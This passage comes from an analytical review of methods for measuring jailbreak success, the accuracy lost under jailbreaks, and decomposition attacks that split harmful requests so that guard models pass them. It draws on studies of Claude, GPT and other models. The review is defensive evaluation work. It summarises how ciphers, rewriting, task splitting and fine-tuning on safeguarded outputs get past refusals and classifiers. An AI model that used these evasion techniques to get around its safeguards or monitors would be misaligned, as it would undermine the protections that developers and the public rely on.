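Fifty questions is also a small sample. If an attack scores 50%, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 64%. Brown and colleagues report margins of only two or three points for most attacks, but these appear to reflect repeated runs on the same fifty questions, and a different fifty could shift the score much more. Halving the interval would take 200 questions, which would require about 19,000 candidates if the same share survived.

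Choosing questions that a weak model failed makes that model look weaker than it is. A question that it gets right half the time still has a 19% chance of passing a filter that requires at least four wrong answers in five runs. Some questions therefore pass because the model was unlucky, and it tends to score higher on them when retested. The filter allowed at most 20% correct answers, but Qwen2.5-7B later scored between 27.6% and 33.2% on the questions without help from a strong model, depending on how many parts it split them into. Using the filtering runs as the attacker's baseline would overstate the uplift by roughly ten points, so the baseline should come from fresh runs.

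Whether a question counts as hard or refused also depends on the model. Larger free models did well on these questions when asked directly, with Qwen2.5-72B scoring 68% and Qwen3-235B scoring 73%. An attacker who can run either starts from a far higher baseline than the one assumed in the pipeline. Among the closed models, o3-mini answered 78% correctly with no attack, which leaves little refused capability to recover.

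Brown and colleagues release the questions only to researchers who apply for access. This keeps dangerous material from spreading and should also keep the questions out of training data, but it means few outsiders can check the answer key.

### Grading answers in free text

The alternative is to use openly dangerous requests and grade whatever the model writes. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind FAR.AI's comparison of four companies, takes this approach with 360 requests. Half state a harmful aim. The other half are technical requests meant to be harmful whatever the user's purpose, and two outside experts rated each of these. The experts agreed less often about chemistry and explosives, where the procedures have more legitimate uses.

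These requests have no answer key, so the researchers built a checklist for each one. They collected ten answers from a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download, and extracted the harmful information from those that complied. A closed model can therefore satisfy the checklist without giving an attacker anything they couldn't get from DeepSeek for free, and it gets no credit for information missing from DeepSeek's answers.

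Three automatic judges, all running on GPT-5.4-mini, score each answer from 0 to 1. One rates how fully the answer complies with the harmful request, one rates its relevance to the attacker's goal, and one estimates how much of the checklist it contains. An answer counts as a success only if it scores at least 0.75 for both compliance and relevance, and at least 0.5 for the checklist.

To validate the judges, five members of FAR.AI's red team labeled 600 answers by hand. The judges matched the human labels on 89.0% of the answers. They accepted 2.3% of the answers that humans considered failures and rejected 23.6% (58 of 246) of those that humans considered successes. This false negative rate was 11% in cybersecurity and 33% in biology, although the biology figure is based on 60 successes and has a 95% interval from 23% to 46%.

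These rates come from a second round of labeling. In the first round, the judges missed 28.5% of successes. Reviewers then relabeled the 84 answers where the judges and humans disagreed, without seeing the earlier verdicts, and sided with the judges on 18. They did not recheck the answers where the two agreed, so the review could only raise the agreement, and any shared mistakes remain.

### How missed successes bias an estimate

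With the overall grading error rates, a jailbreak that actually succeeds on 70% of requests would score about 54%, and in biology it would score about 47%. Even a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below FAR.AI's 75% bar for a universal jailbreak. Grading errors may partly explain why FAR.AI's random search found no universal biology jailbreak on any of the four latest models. They don't make the bar impossible to pass, since ten jailbreaks passed it in biology on the older Grok 4.3.

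The 23.6% also depends on how the researchers chose the answers to label. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, where all the confirmed successes occurred, they took roughly equal numbers of answers that the judges had passed and failed. Humans confirmed 97% of the passes, but found that 58 of the 206 fails (28%) were real successes. When most attacks fail, the judges reject many more answers than they pass, so they can miss more successes. If they pass 20% of answers and the labeled sample is typical, the true success rate is 0.20 × 97% + 0.80 × 28%, or about 42%, and the judges would have missed more than half of the successes. The final labels for Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 contain no successes, so the miss rate on the best-defended models is unknown.

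The effect on a recovered share depends on which scores come from the judges. The table below uses the invented attack with 65 correct answers, a baseline of 30 and a ceiling of 80, and applies FAR.AI's overall error rates:

| Grading | Attack | Baseline | Ceiling | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 65 | 30 | 80 | 70% |
| Same error rates in all three conditions | 50.5 | 24.5 | 61.6 | 70% |
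| Judges grade the attack, an answer key the rest | 50.5 | 30 | 80 | 41% |
| Judges miss only 10% of successes in the other two conditions | 50.5 | 28.6 | 72.5 | 50% |

If the judges' error rates are the same in every condition, the recovered share stays the same, because false positives cancel in the subtraction and misses cancel in the division. The measured uplift still shrinks, from 35 points to 26. But equal error rates are unlikely, since a jailbroken model may answer in code, in fragments or inside a story, and judges probably miss more of those answers than of a helpful-only model's plain ones. Testers who report a recovered share should measure the judges' errors separately in each condition.

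FAR.AI's graders were red-teamers rather than chemists or biologists. For technical requests, they judged only whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to check, not whether it was accurate, so a detailed and confident but wrong protocol would pass. Missed successes make FAR.AI's count too low, while wrong answers counted as successes make it too high as a measure of useful help, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

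Other judges pass too many answers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compares six judges on two sets of human-labeled answers. In one set of 330 answers, none of them refusals, humans counted 73 as successful jailbreaks. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with the humans on 85.5% of the answers, but calling every answer a failure would have agreed on 78%. The judge's precision and F1 score imply that it passed 85 answers, 30 of them wrongly, and missed 18 real successes. The resulting success rate of 26% is close to the humans' 22% only because these errors partly offset each other.

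The best judge in the comparison, JADES, splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Its grades matched the humans' on 95.2% of the same set. Both judges ran on the same underlying model, so the difference comes from the grading method.

The size of the correction also varies. For *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), one annotator labeled 618 answers, most chosen because the automatic grader had been inconsistent or had abstained. The grader had caught 69% of the attacks that the annotator judged successful, but using the annotator's labels raised measured attack success by at most six points for any safeguard, partly because the labels covered only about a quarter of the answers in that analysis.

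### What multiple-choice questions leave out

Multiple-choice questions avoid unreliable judges, but they give the attacker a short list that contains the right answer. In Brown and colleagues' decomposition attack, the weak model sees this list when it writes its innocuous questions. A real attacker has no such list and may not know what to ask. Each question also requires only one answer, while a real project can involve days of work, software tools and laboratory skills.

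When an AI agent works on a computer, a tester can inspect the machine afterwards instead of relying on the agent's account. *LITMUS* (2026) tests agents in real operating systems and grades both what they write and what they change. On 351 cases, its automatic verdicts agreed with human labels slightly more often for the state of the machine (a kappa of 0.960, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than for the agent's words (0.918). The benchmark measures whether agents carry out harmful instructions rather than whether users can recover a difficult capability, but the same kind of check would suit tasks such as writing a working exploit. Zhu and colleagues' preliminary agent test comes closer to measuring recovery because it compares the same tasks with and without a jailbreak, but it used a helpful-only model, which had no refusals to overcome.

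In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices up to 13 hours for long tasks. Some could use several public models with their safeguards on, and others had only the internet without AI. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study has a human baseline and a score with guarded models, but no group used helpful-only models, so it lacks the ceiling needed to calculate a recovered share.

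Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication that they had difficulty overcoming safeguards. This figure comes from an analysis of what participants wrote, and some may have met refusals without mentioning them. Several of the task sets are standard benchmarks, and models may have answered many of the questions without refusing, as they did with WMDP. I read the result as evidence that safeguards rarely obstructed these tasks, but it doesn't show that novices recovered something the models had refused to provide.

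The benefit of AI varied widely between tasks. On one coding task, participants with AI scored 78% and those without it scored 17%. On a long virology design task, the group with AI did no better (53% against 58%), perhaps because the researchers had given all participants the key scientific paper.

Laboratory work requires practical skills that a model can't supply directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial of novices in a physical laboratory. Access to AI did not improve completion of the main sequence of tasks, which represented a virology workflow, but so few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real benefit. Participants with AI did need less time and fewer attempts for cell culture. The study suggests that benchmarks may overestimate how useful AI is to novices. To measure recovered capability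 in a laboratory, researchers would need a third group with a helpful-only model, and many more participants if completions stayed this rare.

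## Measuring how much ability survives a jailbreak

A jailbreak can get a model to answer a question it would otherwise refuse but make the answer less accurate. This loss of accuracy is called the jailbreak tax. Developers have reason to hope the tax is large, because if every attack that gets past the safeguards also makes the model much less capable, attackers still don't get the model the developers were worried about.

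### Scoring the same questions twice

The tester asks the model the same questions with and without a jailbreak and compares the scores. Using the same instructions for every jailbreak would understate how much ability survives, because many jailbreaks make the prompt long or disguise it, and a model may need different instructions to handle each one.

Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking, from a bare request for the answer to instructions to reason first or to criticize a draft. None was best in more than about 20% of cases, and a tester who had fixed one in advance would have underestimated the surviving accuracy by several points on most jailbreaks. The best choice also depended on the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five tested, most often did best with the bare request, while the Opus models made better use of detailed instructions.

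Guessing complicates the comparison. Haiku 4.5 scored 64.6% on GPQA Diamond, the graduate-level science set, and averaged 39.1% under jailbreaks, a loss of 39%. But each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Haiku's lead over guessing fell from about 40 points to 14, a loss of 64%. The same correction raises the loss on this set for the strongest model in the study only from 5.5% to 7.6%. Uncorrected figures therefore understate how much ability weak models lose and how much better strong models hold up.

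The format may also have made the jailbroken models' task too easy. When a question was asked over two messages, the second listed the answer options in plain text. This could help a model that had only half understood a disguised question, but an attacker hiding the subject from a classifier couldn't list the options openly.

### Early evidence that jailbreaks defeat themselves

In 2025, Nikolić and colleagues tried eight attacks on three sizes of Llama 3.1 and some of them on Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the harmless biology and mathematics questions that they had made the models refuse. Accuracy losses ranged from almost nothing to 92%. The 70B version of Llama kept nearly all its accuracy when the attacker overrode the instruction to refuse with a contrary one, retrained the model or filled the prompt with examples of compliance. An attack in which a second model repeatedly rewrites the request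 cut accuracy on grade-school mathematics by 91%. Llama normally solved 94% of these problems, but only about 8% of the answers that this attack extracted were right.

Some attacks restored the model's full accuracy, so the losses under other attacks came from the attacks themselves and not from the refusals. In one word problem about a worker who is paid in cargo, the right answer was 20 kilograms. The jailbroken model misplaced some of the worker's raises and arrived at 7, with a detailed explanation that an attacker who couldn't do the sum would have had no reason to doubt.

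Claude 3.5 Haiku lost less accuracy. Attacks that rewrite the request got it to answer in more than 99% of cases and reduced its accuracy by up to 26%. This experiment is closer than the Llama ones to a real attack on a closed model because it used the refusals Anthropic had trained into Claude.

These results suggested that jailbreaks were partly self-defeating. If better safeguards push attackers towards heavier disguises, and heavier disguises make the model answer worse, then each improvement in the safeguards means that fewer attacks get through and those that do get worse answers. The 2025 data gave no sign that this benefit would fade. The losses were about as large on the 405B Llama as on the 8B one, and they did not depend in any obvious way on difficulty. The worst attack removed more than 80% of the 70B model's accuracy on the hardest competition problems, and even more on the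 grade-school ones.

A stronger closed model also lost much of its ability under attack. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Opus 4 with two attacks of a kind that had beaten Anthropic's earlier classifiers. The model's score on GPQA Diamond fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other, which is not far above guessing. But because the loss varied so much between the two attacks, Cunningham and colleagues thought attackers could probably find others that reduce the model's ability less.

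### Stronger models lose less

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues, all at Anthropic, published a much larger comparison. Most of their 28 jailbreaks came from experienced attackers, either outsiders who had reported them for a reward or specialists at the British and American government institutes. Nineteen hide the text in a cipher, and the other nine use role-play, injected instructions and similar tricks. The researchers ran the jailbreaks on five Claude models and tested Opus 4.6 twice, the second time at maximum thinking effort.

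The table gives averages over the five question sets, calculated from the published scores. The last column is the average of the losses on each set, so it differs slightly from the loss calculated from the averaged scores.

| Model | Normal accuracy | Accuracy under jailbreaks | Points lost | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 61.2% | 40.8% | 20.4 | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 67.9% | 51.9% | 16.0 | 24.3% |
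| Sonnet 4.5 | 70.2% | 57.3% | 12.8 | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 77.6% | 68.4% | 9.2 | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 68.8% | 8.9 | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 83.6% | 76.5% | 7.1 | 7.7% |

Further down the table, the normal scores rise and the losses from jailbreaking shrink, so the jailbroken scores rise faster than the normal ones. At maximum thinking, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 beat an unjailbroken Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets. An attacker would have done better using the newer model with an average jailbreak than using the older one freely.

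Much of the improvement seems to come from models getting better at deciphering the disguised questions. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts from three of the models on GPQA Diamond and found that success in deciphering a question correlated strongly with success in answering it (0.79). Opus 4.5 could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Losses from jailbreaks without ciphers became small earlier, staying in single digits from Sonnet 4 onwards. A handful of ciphers remained hard for every model.

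This trend is the opposite of what Nikolić and colleagues found when they compared the three Llamas, but the models in the two studies hardly overlap in ability. The largest Llama scored 82.8% on WMDP biology, and Haiku 4.5, at the bottom of the Claude range, scored 82.2%. The studies used different question samples and prompts, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the Llamas were all at or below the level where the Claude trend begins.

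The attacks also differed in how much of the original request they preserved. When a second model rewrites a request, it may drop or change something the answer depends on, and a more capable target model can't recover it. Nikolić and colleagues told the rewriting model to leave the question unchanged, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. A cipher preserves all the information for a model that can read it. I therefore expect greater ability to help much more with ciphers than with rewritten requests, although nobody has tested both kinds of attack across the same range of models.

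### Where the loss remains

Most of the 7.7% loss comes from one question set. On problems about DNA cloning, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored 97.0% normally and averaged 73.2% under jailbreaks, a loss of about 25%. The loss averaged 3.5% across the other four sets and was zero on the one about laboratory protocols.

Cloning problems are also an exception to the trend. When Opus 4.6 didn't use extra thinking, the jailbreak lowered its score on them by only 17%. Thinking raised its normal score by 21 points and its jailbroken score by about 10, so the loss grew even though the jailbroken model improved. The scores are consistent with a set of only 33 questions, where each question is worth three points, so the size of this increase is uncertain.

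Zhu and colleagues attribute the pattern to reasoning, which would also explain why the tax was larger on GPQA Diamond than on WMDP biology. For the three strongest models, the five sets fall in nearly the same order whether ranked by how much reasoning helps or by the size of the tax. They call this suggestive because there are only five sets, which also differ in other ways.

A typical jailbreak added about 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to a cloning problem, but only one or two thousand to a question in the other sets. Across the 28 jailbreaks, those that added more text also lowered accuracy more. A model that fails on an enciphered cloning problem may be failing to keep track of a very long text rather than reasoning badly about the biology. This matters for forecasting because the accuracy loss could shrink quickly if models get better at handling long disguised inputs.

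The average loss was much larger in the preliminary agent test, at 40%. The agent, a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, was given 30 open-ended biology research tasks that required calling tools and delegating work to other agents. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak and about 35% on average under nine jailbreaks. The loss ranged from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the jailbreak.

The 40% figure is hard to interpret. When the researchers simply applied the ciphers, the agent deciphered its instructions once and then worked in plain text, where a monitor would have caught it. So they told it to keep its work in cipher throughout, but it did so in only 27.5–76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher. Using the cipher in every turn might have reduced its performance more. But an attacker who put effort into adapting a jailbreak to agents might lose less performance. The strongest automated attack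 reduced performance far more in this test than on single questions. Zhu and colleagues think this is because the attack's text interfered with the task instructions, which an attacker could probably fix.

### Whether the tax counts as protection

A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that a model is safe enough to release. Zhu and colleagues recommend that safety cases for frontier models not rely on jailbreaks making the model meaningfully worse, unless the developer has tested the specific combination of model, jailbreak and task.

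Their best argument for this is the strongest automated attack, which evaded the classifiers on at least 92% of test prompts while reducing accuracy by under 5%. A safety case has to hold against the attacks that work, so this result matters more than the 7.7% average. If jailbreaks were self-defeating in the way the 2025 results suggested, versions of the attack that were better at evading the classifiers should have reduced accuracy more, but they did not.

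The researchers tested evasion with only 25 prompts, so the measured rate of 92% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 75% to 98%. They also counted every exchange that the classifier didn't block as an evasion, which could include some where the model itself refused. These problems affect the estimate of how often the attack works, but not the finding that it didn't reduce the model's ability.

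The next best jailbreak evaded the classifier on two of the three models that have a classifier 84% of the time, but it reduced accuracy by 10–14%. This loss may still weaken some attackers who don't have the best attack. How many depends on how hard the better attacks are to find, which the accuracy scores don't measure.

The study covers only one family of models, tested by Anthropic, the company that makes them. This weakens the trend more than the recommendation. Someone would have to measure the trend in GPT or Gemini models before extending it to them. But a single attack that beats good safeguards with little loss of ability is enough to disprove the general claim that beating them greatly reduces ability, and Anthropic had little to gain from finding such an attack against its own products. Jailbreaks that preserve ability aren't confined to the newest models either. *Eliciting Harmful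 Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports one that caused no loss for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 harmless chemistry tasks.

The use of harmless questions is a more serious weakness. A jailbroken model might hold back when a question is dangerous, and it might also bluff. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) describes models that researchers jailbroke by retraining them to comply. These models claimed to have done things they couldn't do, and readily accepted questions about things that don't exist. An attacker can't retrain a closed model's weights this way, and a jailbreak prompt may not have the same effect. But multiple-choice questions would reveal little bluffing in any model, since they always contain a right answer to pick.

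*Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter test, in which a jailbreak succeeds only if the answer is relevant to the harmful aim, factually correct, complete enough to use and, for procedures, in the right order. Comparing a helpful-only model with a jailbroken one by this standard would directly measure how much ability the jailbreak removes on dangerous tasks.

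Anthropic already makes a cruder version of that comparison. In the tests that Cunningham and colleagues describe, people tried to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and an automatic grader compared the detail in each answer with that in an unguarded model's answer. Against the older classifiers, four jailbreaks produced answers at least half as detailed as the unguarded model's on all eight questions. The published result doesn't distinguish a jailbreak that kept half the detail from one that kept all of it, and it measures detail rather than accuracy.

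The agent test is the best evidence that jailbreaks substantially reduce ability. Dangerous projects are long, and if agents lose 40% of their performance under a jailbreak, a developer could reasonably want credit for that loss. But one simple cipher reduced the agent's performance by only 1.7%, so the average overstates the loss for an attacker who chooses well. That cipher may not get past a classifier, and the study didn't measure evasion and performance loss together on agent tasks. Developers therefore can't yet tell whether any attack both evades classifiers and preserves performance on those tasks, as at least one does on single questions.

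Even a small loss of ability from a jailbreak can matter if the attacker has a good alternative model. Suppose an attacker can freely use a model as good as Sonnet 4.5, which scores about 70% on the five question sets. Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scores about 84%. A jailbreak with the average loss would bring the attacker to between 76% and 77%, recovering 47% of the gap between the two models. On the cloning problems alone, it would recover about a fifth of the gap. The strongest automated attack, which lowered Opus 4.6's score by about 2%, would recover nearly 90%. Whether the loss protects anything therefore depends on which attack the attacker has and which models are freely available, neither of which the developer controls.

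Timm and colleagues did not measure whether the jailbroken answers in their comparison of four companies were accurate. They defend this partly by citing Zhu and colleagues as evidence that the tax "disappears as model capabilities increase". The data show the tax shrinking on short questions, but a quarter of accuracy is still lost on one question set, and more than that in the agent test. Timm and colleagues plan to assess capability more in later editions, which would extend the evidence beyond Anthropic's models.

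As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a replication on a later Claude model or on another developer's closed models. Outsiders could do part of the work through the public interfaces, because the questions are harmless and the normal scores are easy to obtain. They would need their own jailbreaks, since Zhu and colleagues withheld the full text of theirs. Because a blocked request leaves no answer to score, they could measure the tax only for attacks that get past the safeguards, but those are the attacks that need measuring for a safety case.

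## Measuring what many separate queries recover

A tester who grades one answer at a time will miss a decomposition attack, because no single answer is harmful. The attack success rate stays near zero while the attacker assembles what the model refused to give. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) had GPT-4o split 253 harmful computer tasks into 1,522 smaller ones. They showed each smaller task, without its context, to three guard models, which are classifiers trained to spot unsafe requests. The guard models passed about 97% of the smaller tasks. AI agents that carried out these tasks in order completed between 32% and 68% of the original harmful tasks, depending on the model.

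### Scoring the assembled answer

To measure decomposition, the tester has to run the whole attack and grade only the final answer. A weak model that doesn't refuse, called the helper, plays the attacker. It writes the smaller questions and combines the guarded model's replies into the final answer. The misuse uplift is the helper's score with the guarded model minus its score without it.

The helper and the number of calls have to stay fixed because changing either can change the result. A better helper asks better questions, but it also knows more to begin with. More calls give the attacker more material. In tests on GPT-4.1, Brown and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the number of sub-questions.

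A tester can measure the helper's own score by having it answer the task directly or by having it split the task and answer every part itself. The tester needs both scores, because splitting a problem might help a model even if no other model answers the parts. Splitting helped little on Brown and colleagues' biology questions. Their helper got about 30% right when it did every step alone, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

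### Information that gets past a filter

Glukhov and colleagues ran one of the first such measurements in 2024. They had two small models, Mistral 7B and Llama 8B, attack a larger model behind a filter that checked both questions and answers. They took the forbidden questions from the biology and chemistry parts of WMDP, choosing ones that the filter flagged as unsafe. They compared decomposition with a jailbreak in which the small model keeps rewriting the request. Each attack typically took six exchanges.

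| Attacker | Method | Leakage (biology) | Leakage (chemistry) | Flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B | Jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama 8B | Decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama 8B | Jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Leakage is the gain in the logarithm of the attacker's confidence in the right answer, multiplied by the final confidence. With natural logarithms, for an attacker who starts by guessing among four options, a leakage of 0.95 means confidence rose from 25% to about 81%, and 0.43 means it rose to about 55%. Decomposition leaked more in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance.

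Glukhov and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because decomposition gets something useful from every exchange, while a jailbreak has to get past the filter and obtain a clear answer to the whole question in the same exchange, and these aims conflict.

Brown and colleagues later criticized the experiment because strong commercial models answer WMDP questions when asked plainly, and splitting the questions makes the answers less accurate. The refusals in Glukhov and colleagues' test came from the filter they had added. Their result is good evidence that information can pass a filter in pieces, but we can learn little from it about what closed models withheld at the time.

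### A strong model and a weak one together

In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) paired Claude 3 models, which refused harmful programming tasks, with weaker models that mostly complied. They reasoned that many harmful tasks combine difficult but harmless work with easy harmful work. The strong model can do the difficult work without producing anything objectionable.

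The researchers designed the split themselves for a set of 300 tasks that required working code with a deliberate security flaw. The weak model had to design the split for another set, which required 130 hacking scripts. GPT-4 judged whether the results would work. The table shows success rates with Claude 3 Opus as the strong model.

| Task | Weak model | Weak model alone | Weak model alone, task split | Opus alone | Both together |
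|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code | Llama 2 70B | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code | Mistral 7B | 24.3% | 17.0% | 0.0% | 49.7% |
| Flawed code | Mixtral 8x7B | 25.3% | 16.3% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| Hacking scripts | Mistral 7B | 2.3% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 5.4% |
| Hacking scripts | Mixtral 8x7B | 10.8% | 8.5% | 1.5% | 21.5% |

Splitting the task didn't help the weak models on their own, and usually made them slightly worse, so the gain came from Claude Opus's answers. The size of the gain depended heavily on the weak model. On the flawed-code tasks, Opus added about 39 points to Llama 2 70B's better solo score, 25 to Mistral 7B's and 6 to Mixtral's. A tester who had tried only Mixtral would have thought Opus nearly harmless in this role, so it makes sense to report uplift for several weak models.

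GPT-4 judged the code without running it, so the exact rates are uncertain, but a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for judging errors to explain. A more serious problem is that Jones and colleagues did not try hard to jailbreak Claude, so their results don't show whether decomposition recovers more than a jailbreak would. According to Brown and colleagues, later models such as GPT-4o don't refuse the example tasks, so the same tasks would no longer measure refused capability.

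### Twelve calls per question

Brown and colleagues compared the two kinds of attack on questions they had filtered to be hard and refused. Each attack could call the guarded model up to twelve times for each of the fifty biology questions. The helper was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that anyone can download. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly. It includes the best of four jailbreaks and the better of two decomposition attacks.

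| Guarded model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Best decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% |

Decomposition had by far its largest lead over the jailbreaks on GPT-5. The model refused nearly every whole question, and the jailbreaks seldom changed that, but it answered 48.3% of the sub-questions. On Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the jailbreaks mostly got past refusals and did as well as decomposition or better.

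A successful jailbreak lets the strong model reason about the whole question. In a decomposition attack, a small model chooses what to ask and combines the replies, and it can make mistakes in either step. This is probably also why splitting the WMDP questions made the answers worse. Decomposition loses some capability too, so it is worth using only if jailbreaks fail.

How often a model refuses plain requests doesn't predict which kind of attack will work better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave away less than o3 when asked directly, but was easier to jailbreak. The two kinds of attack worked equally well on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted plain requests almost as well as GPT-5.

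The jailbreaks in this comparison were also weak, because each had only twelve calls and small models wrote many of the prompts. A skilled person with more time would probably get more than 18.7% out of GPT-5.

The scoring favors decomposition too. In that attack, the helper always picks one of the four options, so it would get about 30% right even without any information from GPT-5. A refused jailbreak scores zero, although a real attacker would then use the helper's answer instead. If every failed jailbreak on GPT-5 was a visible refusal, and the helper got 30% of those questions right, the attacker would score 18.7% + 0.30 × 81.3%, or about 43%. Decomposition's lead would shrink from 32 points to about 8, and its lead on o3 would disappear. Some of the failures were probably wrong answers that the attacker couldn't recognize as wrong, so the right correction is smaller than this but still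 above zero.

### How much of GPT-5 the attack recovered

These numbers are enough for a rough estimate of the recovered share. The helper's score of about 30% is the attacker's baseline. Brown and colleagues kept only questions on which three strong and willing models agreed, so by construction the ceiling is close to 100%. That gives

recovered share = (50.6 − 30) / (100 − 30) = 29%

Without its refusals, GPT-5 might still score below 100%, because it might disagree with the answer key on some questions, and nobody outside OpenAI can run it that way to check. Using 88.7%, the highest score any model reached under any attack, as the ceiling raises the share from 29% to 35%, or to 40% if the baseline is also pure guessing. With the helper's best solo score of 33.2% as the baseline and a ceiling of 100%, the share is 26%. The small number of questions matters more than any of these choices.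 Even with the baseline and ceiling fixed, sampling error on fifty questions gives the 29% estimate a range of about 10% to 50%.

So decomposition recovered about 30% of what GPT-5 could have added for this attacker. The best jailbreak recovered at most 19%, even with the generous correction for refusals.

An attacker with a better free model gains less from GPT-5. In a separate test with six sub-questions per task, Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone and 78% with GPT-5's help, while Qwen3-235B stayed at 73%. The attacker with Qwen2.5-72B ends up far more capable than the one with the small helper, but gains only about half as many points from GPT-5.

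Llama 3.1 405B seemed to gain much more, rising from 34% to 71%, but it started low partly because it refused many of the questions itself. An attacker could remove those refusals, so 34% is too low a baseline, and the 37-point gain is larger than GPT-5's contribution.

### Measurements on 2026 models

All the guarded models in Brown and colleagues' table date from 2025 or earlier. Kothamasu and colleagues tested newer ones, though on a different kind of task. Their agents worked in a simulated company with databases, code repositories and a chat system, and the harmful tasks included data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records. In the split condition, they cleared the agent's conversation history after every small task. They graded mostly by automatically checking what had changed on the systems.

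| Model | Refused, whole task | Refused at least one part | Completed, whole task | Completed, split task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93% | 9% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94% | 17% | 0% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96% | 15% | 0% | 43% |
| GLM-5.3 (downloadable) | 90% | 6% | 3% | 53% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B (downloadable) | 24% | 2% | 16% | 32% |

The newest closed models completed fewer split tasks than GPT-5, but better safeguards explain only part of this. Refusals accounted for 32% of GPT-5.6 Sol's failures and 26% of Claude Opus 5's. In the rest, the agent tried to do the work and got it wrong. Kothamasu and colleagues read the logs and attributed these errors to overthinking.

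A small Llama model with its refusals removed completed none of the whole tasks. Against that baseline, the uplift is 48 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 43 for Claude Opus 5. However, the Llama model never attempted the split tasks, and GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, completed 53% of them. With GLM-5.3 as the baseline, GPT-5 added about 11 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 added nothing. The benchmark is strong evidence that splitting tasks still gets past refusals in 2026, but weak evidence that it gives attackers an ability they lacked. It also lacks an upper bound to compare these scores with, because nobody ran the closed models without refusals.

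*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) does include a ceiling, and it calculates the recovered share, which it calls "performance gap recovered". The researchers trained free models on a guarded model's answers to harmless-looking questions, then graded them on eight chemical-weapons tasks. The best free model recovered about 40% of the gap between its original performance and that of a jailbroken Claude 3.5 Sonnet. As a control, the researchers repeated the process with answers the free models had written themselves, which produced little or no improvement.

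In a separate comparison, they estimated how much the safeguards reduced recovery. Harmful answers recovered 51% of the gap and harmless ones 34%, so restricting the attacker to harmless answers cut recovery by about a third. Harmless answers from a newer guarded model, Claude 4 Opus, more than offset this reduction by recovering 71% of the same gap. The upper end of that gap was still the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

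The grading method affected these figures a lot. Comparing answers step by step gave a recovered share of 39% for the best free model, while counting technical keywords gave 62%. Human experts agreed with the step-by-step verdicts 88% of the time and with the keyword counts 75% of the time, so 39% is the better figure to use.

### Repeated tries and long chains of steps

Repeated tries help an attacker who needs only one success, but a project that needs every step to succeed becomes less likely to work as steps are added. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of working at least once in 20 tries (1 − 0.95^20). A project with ten steps, each 90% likely to succeed, has only a 35% chance of completing all ten (0.9^10). Both figures assume that the outcomes are independent.

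Tries on the same question are often not independent in the way the formula needs, because some questions are much easier to get answered than others. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe these differences with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. For a large number of tries N, they predict the success rate from a smaller number n:

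success after N tries ≈ 1 − (1 − success after n tries) × (n / N)^α

The parameter α is small if many questions are nearly hopeless. Suppose it is 0.4 and the average chance per try is still 5%. Then 20 tries succeed on about 41% of questions, compared with 64% if every question had the same chance. A thousand tries succeed on about 86%, compared with practically 100%. With this α, each tenfold increase in tries removes about 60% of the remaining failures.

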